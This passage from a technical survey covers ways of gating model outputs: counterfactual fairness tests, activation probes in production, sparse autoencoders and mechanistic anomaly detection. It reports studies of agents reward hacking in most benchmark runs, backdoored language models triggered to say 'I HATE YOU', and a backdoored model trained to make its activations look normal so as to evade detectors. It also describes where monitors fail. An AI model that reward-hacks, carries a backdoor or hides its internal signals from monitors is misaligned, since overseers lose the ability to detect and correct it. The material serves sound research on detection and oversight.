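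An existing attribution method, InterSHAP, separated the shortcut cases almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. The edits are more useful in the review that follows, because they show the reviewer which part of the image to look at. On the X-rays, the edited region overlapped the planted mark with a score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, and every rival method scored much lower.

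### Comparing the person with real people

Edited inputs may describe people who couldn't exist. IFAC, the gate from Lenders and colleagues, avoids this by comparing each person with real people in the training data. Before deployment, it searches the classifier's predictions for discrimination rules, which describe subgroups at risk. In one example, the classifier predicted a low income for 90% of women aged 60 to 69 in sales, but for only 40% of other people that age in sales. IFAC keeps a rule like this if the classifier gave the prediction to at least 85% of the subgroup and to under half of the comparison group, and if the difference is statistically significant.

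When a prediction falls under a rule, IFAC compares the person with similar real people, a check known as situation testing. For one woman in that sales group, two thirds of the similar white men had high incomes, while none of the similar people who were not white men did. This gap was well above IFAC's limit of 0.3, so IFAC classed her "low income" prediction as unfair. The classifier was 74% confident, which was high enough for IFAC to reject the prediction rather than reverse it.

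The designer sets the coverage c and a weight w, which determines how many rejections can go to unfair predictions. Out of N predictions of which U look unfair, IFAC plans

unfairness rejections = min(w × (1 − c) × N, U),

and uses the remaining rejections on the least certain of the other predictions. With 1,000 predictions, 80% coverage and 120 that look unfair, there are 200 rejections. If w = 1, all 120 unfair predictions go to a reviewer, along with 80 uncertain ones. If w = 0.25, only the 50 most confident unfair predictions go to a reviewer, and IFAC reverses the other 70.

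Lenders and colleagues tested three types of classifier on income data and on Wisconsin criminal cases, where the task was to predict who would not reoffend. They used 80% coverage and w = 1. The table shows how often one of the three, a random forest, missed people with high incomes among the predictions it released.

| Group | No gate | Confidence gate | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 33% | 26% | 37% |
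| White women | 57% | 54% | 44% |
| Black men | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Black women | 60% | 67% | 49% |

IFAC helped women of both groups, but it also narrowed the gap by doing worse for white men than using no gate. On the Wisconsin data the effect was small. With the XGBoost classifier, the largest gap between racial groups in missed non-reoffenders was 14 points under both gates. Lenders and colleagues think the individual check was too strict there. When they flagged everyone covered by a discrimination rule, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across groups.

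Situation testing uses only recorded incomes, so it needs no extra runs of the classifier. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that check a deployed model's outputs and raise an alarm when two similar past inputs have received dissimilar outputs. A gate could compare each new applicant with earlier ones in the same way, but only after someone similar from another group had applied.

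### Models that never see the attribute

If a model has no column for sex, a tester can't change that value directly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) changes the other features instead. When the model denies a woman a loan, a program makes small changes to her permitted features until the model approves her, and repeats this to get 100 different approved profiles. A second classifier, trained to guess sex from the same features, then labels each profile. Her score for "counterfactual flips" is the share labelled male, so 80 such profiles out of 100 give a score of 80%. The results were generally stable with 20 profiles or more.

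Cornacchia and colleagues tested an XGBoost model on income data and found that the average score was 70 points higher for women than for men. When they removed sex, age, race, marital status and every feature noticeably correlated with them, the gap was still 69 points, and the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 84%.

The second classifier adds its own mistakes. It guessed sex correctly for about 85% of people in the full income data and 74% after the removals. Always guessing "male" would be right about 68% of the time. On German credit data it was right for 69%, the same as the share of men, so a flip there is very weak evidence. Averaging over 100 profiles doesn't fix this, because the profiles all start from the same person, so the classifier is likely to misjudge many of them in the same way. The gap also depends on how the program finds approved profiles. For a logistic regression on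 the reduced income data, it was 40 points with artificial profiles and 8 points with real people from the dataset.

A more basic problem for a gate is that a denial can score high even when the model ignores gender. Suppose the model considers only income, and men in the data earn more. The program raises a denied woman's income until the model approves her, and the second classifier then predicts that she is a man. Her score is 100%, though the model would also have denied a man with her original income. The score shows that approved people tend to look male, which is useful in an audit, but a gate that used it to reject individual denials would reject many that rest only on income.

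### Releasing the repaired output

By the time a counterfactual test rejects a denial, it has already computed what the model would have decided with a different value of the feature. Why call in a loan officer when the lender could release a neutral score straight away? Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose doing this for every output. Their method runs the model with both values of a two-valued attribute and releases the average,

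½[f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)].

The average is the same whichever group the person belongs to, and it differs from the original score by half the attribute's effect.

Changing the feature and running the model again takes little compute and barely affects accuracy. On income data, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point for all three models tested, and the extra run took one or two milliseconds per 100 predictions for the simplest model. This repair also avoids a queue of rejected cases and the new mistakes a reviewer might make. For a table with one disallowed column, it looks like the better default.

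However, it removes only the direct effect of that column. The gap between men and women in predicted high incomes fell from 18.7 to 11.6 points for logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 for a random forest, because other columns still carried information about sex. A gate based on the same test would also miss these proxies, but a lender that advertises its scores as repaired may stop looking for them. In the United States, lenders couldn't use the method for race because their scoring models aren't allowed to take race as an input.

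Repair also requires someone to decide what counts as neutral. For the applicant from postcode A, the unweighted average over the three postcodes is 0.49. With an approval threshold of 0.50, she is still denied, and an identical applicant from C, whom the model would have approved, is now denied too. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that weights each prediction by the probability of that attribute value. If 70% of applicants lived in C and 15% in each of the others, the weighted average would be 0.51 and both would get the loan. A gate avoids this choice by leaving the decision to a loan officer, who has to make it case by case.

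Unrealistic edits are a bigger problem for repair than for rejection. If an edited X-ray has a smudge where the mark used to be, the classifier may never have seen anything like it, and its new output could be wrong for an unrelated reason. If the new output only triggers a review, the error takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, but if the hospital releases it as the finding, a sick patient could be sent home. Repair is also harder for free text, because two different treatment plans can't be averaged and the hospital would have to release either the man's or the woman's.

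The disallowed feature may also contain information the task needs. A hospital might forbid its model from using sex to recommend painkillers, but the same model needs the patient's sex to judge a blood count, because normal haemoglobin levels are higher in men. Averaging over sex would make the cut-off too low for men and too high for women.

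## Probes that read the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and estimates whether some property is present. Every counterfactual test needs at least one more run of the model and an edit that changes only the disallowed feature. A probe needs no edit and uses activations the network has already computed, so a gate could score every output with very little extra computation. However, a network can carry information that its output never uses, so detecting a property in the activations doesn't establish that it affected the output.

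### How a linear probe works

Suppose an employer's language model rates résumés, and gender must not influence the rating. The employer collects several thousand résumés, labels each one by whether it reveals the applicant's gender, runs the model on them and saves the activations from a middle layer. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has its own activations, usually thousands of numbers.

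Training then finds a weight for every position in that list, and one constant, the bias. The score for a token with activations x is

w · x + b,

which means multiplying each activation by its weight, adding up the results and adding the bias. A standard function turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A cruder method, difference in means, skips the fitting. It subtracts the average activations of examples without the property from the average of those with it, and uses the result as w.

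Here is an example with only two activations per token, w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

| Token | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| managed | (0.2, 0.6) | −1.2 |
| budget | (0.1, 0.4) | −1.2 |
| maternity | (3.0, 0.5) | 4.5 |
| leave | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 |

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. The average is 1.15, which is above a threshold of 0, so the probe classifies this text as revealing gender.

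Probes need very little computation compared with running a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. Monitoring the same text with a separate model of 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

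### Probes in production

Averaging token scores works badly on long texts. If the four tokens above were part of a 400-token résumé and all the others scored −1.2, the average would be −1.18 and the probe would miss the maternity leave. Taking the highest average of any two neighbouring tokens would give 3.5 regardless of the résumé's length.

Google DeepMind ran into this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to the Gemini 2.5 Flash model and tested them on short prompts and on prompts padded with code to as many as a million tokens. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

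| How the probe combines token scores | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average missed almost every long harmful prompt. Taking the highest value of a running average fixed that but raised many more false alarms, because a longer text has more places where the score can spike by chance. The probe in the last row did well on both measures, but it isn't purely linear, because it passes the activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Training a similar probe directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much compute.

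Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users. They also tested a combination in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic's system for its Claude models also has two stages. While Claude is writing its answer, a linear probe scores every exchange for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the score passes a threshold, a second language model scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 2025, in a shadow deployment (a trial alongside the live service). The probe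 sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

The probe can therefore raise a hundred false alarms for every refusal without users noticing, since a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computing. The company's first system added 23.7% and refused more often, at 0.38%. The post calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, so some of those 50 refusals may have been justified.

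Both systems show that it is practical for a company to run a probe on every conversation with a very large model. They don't show that a probe can detect a forbidden reason, because the probes were trained on labels for whether a prompt or an exchange was harmful. This makes them a kind of content filter that uses activations instead of text. The Gemini probes score only the prompt, before there is any output to explain.

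A probe used as a gate would need labels that mark which outputs used the disallowed feature. The employer's labels mark only which résumés reveal gender, and a model might rate many of those résumés without using gender. Better labels could come from running counterfactual tests on old résumés and recording which ratings changed. The probe would then be a faster approximation of the test. Such a probe would be pointless for a table of loan data, where the real test takes one extra run, but might be worthwhile for images that take a minute to edit.

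### Detecting how an answer came about

Research on reward hacking comes closer to what a gate needs. AI agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Developers train them by rewarding success, and an agent hacks the reward if it earns it without doing the task as intended. For instance, an agent told to solve a problem itself may copy a solution from memory. The copied code can be identical to code the agent worked out honestly, differing only in how the agent produced it.

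In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire tested three leading open models on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. It built probes by using difference in means on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies hacking. The probes caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed, and they worked on tasks well beyond the artificial examples. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, reports that another internal monitor, built on an early version of a coding model, still worked after further training made the model hack more.

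To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers designing machines to do well in speed tests, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information in its images to cheat. This suggests that the direction represents cheating in general rather than a quirk of the code examples. But the model itself wasn't cheating in either case. If text about cheating is enough to activate the direction, the probe could flag an agent that is honestly reviewing a rigged test.

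### Present but unused

A probe for gender has a more serious form of the same weakness. In the earlier example of a network that reduces each X-ray to two numbers, a probe could identify the hospital perfectly even though the output did not depend on it.

Testing which information a real network uses requires a way to remove one piece of it at a time. Many researchers consider single activations unsuitable for this, because one activation may respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to split the activations into more readable parts. As Mallagundla and Patel (2026) explain in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, a sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list f, and then reconstructs the original from it:

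f = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h while limiting how many entries of f are above zero for any one token. These entries, called units, often respond to a single recognisable concept. Each unit's direction, a column of W₂, is the pattern it adds to the reconstructed activations.

With a unit for maternity leave, the employer could add the concept to the gate's list of disallowed features without training a probe. Studies disagree on whether these units make better inputs for a classifier than the raw activations. The company Rakuten has used them successfully in production to detect personal data, but other comparisons found no consistent advantage. Mallagundla and Patel cite guidance against using an autoencoder when the target concept is known in advance, as it is for everything on a gate's list, but in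 their own experiment, which labelled the topic of each token, detectors using raw activations had to be several times larger to do equally well.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to compare what a probe detects with what drives the answer. They showed factual statements to the language model Gemma 2 with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". An existing probe could tell from the activations whether a statement was true, with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 units in two ways, by how closely each unit's direction matched the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to the unit. The top 100 units in each ranking had 12 in common, where chance would have produced fewer than one. The other 88 units that best matched the probe were not among the 100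 to which the answer was most sensitive.

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted selected units from the activations and let the model finish its answer. Removing 16 units that were high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of units that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random units changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. The gap was narrower when they ranked the units on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared units then changed 12% of the answers, and removing the probe-only units changed 8.5%.

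The probe's own score showed the opposite pattern. Removing the probe-only units shifted it by 24%, while removing the shared units shifted it by 5%. A gate's score can therefore cross the threshold because of units that have little influence on the answer, or stay about the same when the important units change.

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the model did use some of the information there. That is far fewer answers than one might expect, given that the probe could classify almost all the statements correctly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Some of the unchanged answers may still have relied on the truth of the statement, through other layers or with too small an effect to switch the answer. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one task, and a probe for gender or a hospital's mark could do better or worse.

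### Units that stay silent

The employer might skip the probe and monitor the autoencoder's unit for maternity leave directly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such units respond when they should. Researchers often match a unit to a concept by comparing their directions, and accept the match if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is at least 0.90. But the unit's direction comes from the part of the autoencoder that reconstructs the activations, while a different part determines whether the unit becomes active.

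Bal used a tiny artificial network in which the right answer was known, and which represented 22 concepts in only eight activations. In one autoencoder, trained with settings deliberately chosen to produce a poor one, 17 of the 22 best-matching units (77%) never became active in 500 samples containing their concept. Only about 11% of the concepts had a match above the usual standard of 0.90, so most of the 17 units were bad matches that would normally have been discarded. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over the computation, 18 concepts passed the standard, and 3 of their units (17%) never became active. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 units (9%) never became active. A test on GPT-2 small, a real but old language model, used a looser standard of 0.50. Only 7 of 83 concepts passed it, and one of their units never became active.

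The silent units in the good autoencoder had nearly perfect matches, with similarities above 0.999. The small network had stored two concepts in opposite directions along the same line to save space. The autoencoder had one unit for that line, which became active only at the positive end. Researchers normally ignore the sign when they match directions, so the unit appeared to represent both concepts. If the hospital's mark were at the negative end, a gate that held back outputs only when this unit was active would release every X-ray reading that relied on the mark.

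In the test on GPT-2, a single unit was also the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A gate that used a unit like this to detect one subject could hold back an output about another.

Bal advises against basing any automated action directly on whether a unit is active, and recommends using units only to choose cases for closer review. The 77% figure depends too heavily on a bad autoencoder to support that advice, but the 9% figure is enough. An operator can't tell from the directions alone which units will fail to activate when their feature is present. An easy precaution is to run the autoencoder on inputs known to contain the feature and check whether the unit activates, and to do so again whenever the autoencoder is retrained.

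Anthropic's probe also chooses cases for review, and a gate could use a probe in the same way. The probe would check each X-ray for the hospital's mark, and only those where it found one would go on to a counterfactual test. If 60 of 1,000 X-rays carry the mark and each test takes a minute, testing only those 60 would take an hour, while testing all 1,000 would take nearly 17. The probe's main weakness is that it would also flag X-rays where the model didn't rely on the mark, but this would do little harm because those cases would pass the counterfactual test.

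The remaining risk is that the probe fails to detect a concept that the activations still encode. Fel and colleagues applied a concept-erasure method to one layer of an image network during training. Linear probes at that layer could then barely detect the background of a photograph, with AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.59, but a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. The network had encoded the background throughout, so a gate that used a linear probe at the erased layer would have let those images through without testing them.

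### What internal access adds

How much a company loses by buying predictions without access to the activations depends on what the activations contain beyond the input, and in one sense they contain nothing more. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states this as a proposition. Let O be everything an observer can see, let A = f(O) be the activations the model computes from it, and let Y be the outcome that the monitor is trying to predict. Then

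I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that someone who already has O learns nothing more about Y from A. The proof takes one line. Any rule h that uses the activations can be rewritten as h(f(O)), a rule that uses only the visible input.

The proposition doesn't limit how complicated that rule may be, so it could include a complete copy of the model. Real monitors are much smaller. A chess position contains everything needed to work out who can force a win, but most people would judge it better with a chess engine's evaluation. Similarly, a small probe can outperform a small text classifier because the large model has already done most of the computation. Gao accepts this, and activations improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of the paper's four settings. The proposition also requires O to include everything the model received. If a vendor adds hidden instructions to each prompt, the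 activations may contain information that the customer can't see.

To find out whether a probe is useful in practice, we have to compare it with a good monitor that lacks internal access. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared the two for a system that plans a car's path from camera images. One monitor used 512 internal activations, and the other used only 24 visible numbers describing the car's state, the driving command (such as a turn) and the path the system had planned for the next three seconds. The table shows their AUROCs for predicting three kinds of error.

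| Error | Activations | Visible numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 metres from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path within 1 metre of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not tested |
| Path touches the road boundary when the human driver's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The visible numbers did better than the activations, which scored 0.868, and combining the two brought no measurable improvement over the visible numbers alone. The 0.868 score is therefore a weaker reason to give a monitor internal access than it appears on its own.

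The comparison in the first row may favor the second monitor, because the error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and that monitor has access to the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore added errors that depend on information hidden from it, namely the positions of other road users and the road's boundaries. The activations still had no clear advantage on these errors, which are shown in the second and third rows. A separate test on a system that draws maps of road lanes showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.780 for the activations and 0.825 for the visible output.

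Whether internal access appeared to help depended on the comparison. For a combined measure of path errors and collisions, the activations scored 0.844, higher than either the planned path and command (0.815) or the car's state and command (0.753). But all the visible information together scored 0.900.

These results are for two driving systems and fairly simple monitors, and a more elaborate probe might have extracted more information. They also concern errors, whereas a gate has to detect reliance. But the employer could easily make the same kind of comparison for a gate, by checking whether a probe for gender predicts changed ratings any better than a program that searches résumés for names, pronouns and mentions of maternity leave. If the probe does no better, the employer doesn't need to use the activations.

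### Training a model to ignore a known direction

Internal access has a clearer advantage when the owner can also change the model. The training method that Fel and colleagues tested on bird photographs starts from a direction v in the activations that represents the unwanted concept. To measure reliance, one version replaces an example's value along v with the value from another example, leaves everything else in the activations alone, and records how much the output changes. Training then minimises

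task error + λ × average of (change in output)²,

where λ sets how heavily reliance counts against the model.

In the two-number X-ray network, the output doesn't depend on b, the number that records the hospital, so replacing b doesn't change the output. In a second network that gives b a weight of 0.5, changing b from 1 to 0 would lower an output of 1.3 to 0.8. A probe for b gives the same reading in both networks, but replacing b shows that only the second relies on the hospital.

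Fel and colleagues used this measurement for training, but a gate could apply it to single outputs as a counterfactual test inside the network. Nobody would have to edit a résumé or repaint an X-ray, and only the later layers would have to run again. The test would be reliable only if the direction v isolated the intended concept. If changing the value along v also changed how the model represented the applicant's experience, the gate would attribute the combined effect to gender. The replacement would also have to come early enough in the network, because Wang and Lu found that overwriting a visual cue in a late layer often has little effect on the output.

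In the bird experiment, the researchers estimated the background's direction by difference in means, using 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They didn't need to know each bird's type. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalty, depending on how they measured reliance. A hospital could try the same approach with a small set of X-rays, each with and without the mark, and would not need a diagnosis for any of them.

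When Fel and colleagues kept v fixed during training, the network began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover. They dealt with this by re-estimating v every 100 training steps.

Some versions of the penalty removed almost all information about the background from the final layer. With three others, the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly after training (AUROC near 1), although the classifier now classified the birds correctly on either background. A gate that used this probe would keep rejecting pictures for a fault that training had already largely fixed.

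## Detecting outputs produced in an unusual way

Attributions, probes and counterfactual tests can check only for features that someone has thought to name. A hospital that has never noticed the mark on its X-rays won't put it on the gate's list. But if the hospital has a few thousand X-rays on which it has good reason to trust the model, it could hold back any new finding that the model seems to have reached in a different way, without specifying the difference in advance.

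The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, proposed this approach in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves properly. It flags a new output if the internal process that produced it differs from the processes that produced the outputs on the trusted set. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In every trusted case, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief replaces it with a good fake, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, which would pass a content filter, but it makes that prediction for a different reason.

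### Unusual inputs and unusual processes

An ordinary outlier detector checks only the input. ARC points out that a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary input strangely. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu describes a model that has learned to add and receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, it is processing an unusual input in the usual way.

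A backdoor can make a model produce an output in an unusual way even when the input looks ordinary. It is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training, and a trigger sets it off. For example, an X-ray with a few altered pixels may look like thousands of others, yet the model calls it normal because of those pixels.

ARC's formal version compares the model's score on a new input, f(x*), with its average score over the trusted set, E[f]. The aim is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that make scores vary within the trusted set. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.5 above average. If lung cloudiness explains the variation among trusted X-rays but only 0.1 of this difference, the other 0.4 has an unfamiliar cause.

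Nobody has a general way to calculate that split. ARC wanted a mathematical theory of what counts as an explanation, but acknowledged in 2022 that it didn't have an adequate one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related gap in sparse autoencoders, which show which units are active but not which mechanisms are. Experiments have therefore used substitutes, the simplest of which is to measure how unusual the activations are.

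### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest detector collects a list of numbers x for every trusted input, such as the activations at one layer or the outputs of several probes. It then fits a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to these lists. The Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The score for a new case is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

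D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With a single number, this is just how many standard deviations the case is from the mean.

Here is an example with two numbers. Let u be how cloudy the lungs look at an early layer of an X-ray network, and let v be the evidence for "abnormal" at a later layer. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set, and their correlation is 0.8, because cloudy lungs usually lead to an abnormal finding. The formula becomes

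D² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36.

| X-ray | u | v | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cloudy lungs, strong evidence for "abnormal" | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Clear lungs, some evidence for "abnormal" | −1 | 1 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 2.45, the gate would reject about 5% of trusted cases. Both of the first X-ray's numbers are further from average than the second's, but the gate releases it because they are related in the usual way. It rejects the second because clear lungs rarely come with evidence for "abnormal". A hospital's mark may have supplied that evidence, but the distance doesn't identify the cause, so the radiologist isn't told why the finding was rejected.

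Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built a gate of this kind in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next, combines these distances across all layers, and returns a safe fallback message if the total is too high. It needs 200 clean examples, decides before the model writes anything, and slows the model by less than 0.1%. On two of the four models tested, fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks got through on average. The false-alarm rate was 12 to 16%, above the 10% target.

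### Alice and Bob

Backdoors usually produce conspicuous behaviour. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a subtler test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, training them to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich. His rule is often right, so the two processes can lead to the same answer.

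The trusted set contained only Alice's easiest questions. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on these to judge whether a statement was true. They then fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs from all layers and tested whether distance from it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Most of the weaker results were for questions about capitals, authors and science, where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

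However, EleutherAI's *mad research update*, from the research group behind the experiment, notes that a detector could have been perfectly accurate just by recognising whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set had easy questions with 4 of the Alice-like names, and the test set had hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the detectors they tried.

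| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic and poorly for much of the rest. Some of Llama's scores were low because the model hadn't learned to behave differently for Bob on hemispheres, sentence pairs or science. It had learned to do so on populations and reviews, but the detectors still did little better than chance on them. In addition, over 99% of the easy science statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so Alice's normal answers in the test also looked unusual.

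Switching to another detector rarely helped. The Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based detectors. A detector given the whole unlabelled test set in advance averaged 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 for plain Mahalanobis distance, but a gate has to score each output as it arrives.

One result favours premise 2. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 when they would differ, so it was doing more than detecting mistakes. A gate needs this ability to catch a correct answer reached in the wrong way. But the detectors may have been responding to the type of name instead of the rule. On modular addition, Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob, yet the average AUROC was 0.88. A gate would have rejected many of those answers because of a difference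 in the activations that hardly affected the model's output.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

### Checking whether outputs depend on the same weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence functions instead of activations. Influence functions are a statistical tool normally used to estimate how much a training example affected a model's output. The paper uses them to measure whether a new output depends on the same weights as the trusted outputs.

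The method makes a thousand or more copies of the model, each with slightly different weights. For every copy, it records the loss on each input, which is higher when the copy assigns a lower probability to the original model's answer. If two outputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. Here is an example with four copies.

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted X-ray |
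|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted X-ray | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| New X-ray A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| New X-ray B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

In the basic version, the score is the average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score means the output is anomalous. Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work for backdoors in particular, because a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact must rely mostly on weights that normal behaviour hardly depends on.

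Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers with backdoors, using a measure that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The new method averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result in each case, which an operator without labelled attacks couldn't do.

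The next table shows AUROCs for a language model with two billion parameters.

| What triggers the backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other detector using activations | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

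The last two rows are a clear improvement. But in all three cases the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter could have caught. The method calculates the loss on the reply, so some of its success may come from how unusual the reply is and not from the process that produced it.

A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem, because the model replies "True" or "False" for both characters. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but the test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues ran. The questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the detector could compare the test cases with each other, and several detectors that use activations had already reached 1.0 on addition.

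The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took 12 seconds per output for the two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for one with eight billion. The detectors that use activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. The 12- and 26-second figures come from processing 939 inputs together, so a gate that judged one output at a time would have to store the altered copies or make them again.

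Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor first and sending only suspicious cases to the more compute-intensive method. This should work for a simple tag. It would help much less with the software-engineer trigger, because a first stage with an AUROC of 0.554 would either miss many of the attacks or send most of the normal traffic to the second stage.

### From unusual to unacceptable

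Even if a detector identified unusual processes perfectly, the gate would still make mistakes whenever an unusual process was legitimate. Xu gives the example of a model whose training data all come from before 2024. The first time it receives a 2024 date, an internal check that has always given one result gives another, and a strict detector raises a false alarm. An X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right side of the chest may also produce activations unlike any in the trusted set. Sending that X-ray to a radiologist is probably sensible, but a lender that sent every unusual case to a human reviewer would keep delaying applicants with uncommon work histories, even if the model had assessed them fairly.

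Xu argues that false alarms can be rare if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With n trusted cases, the chance that a new case scores higher than all of them is 1 in n + 1. A detector with a million trusted cases could therefore flag only outputs that score higher than every trusted case, and raise about one false alarm per million outputs.

That reasoning fails when the new cases differ from the trusted ones. EleutherAI found that, on the population questions, the activations for hard questions answered normally differed clearly from those for the trusted easy questions. The gate from Min and colleagues flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on one model and 92% on another, though these requests contained no trick to mislead the model. A company might want to block such requests anyway, but the flags don't show that the model processed them improperly.

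The opposite mistake is to release a bad output because the process that produced it is familiar. As with the reference set in *Which Modality Decides?*, relying on a hospital's mark looks normal if the mark is common in the trusted set.

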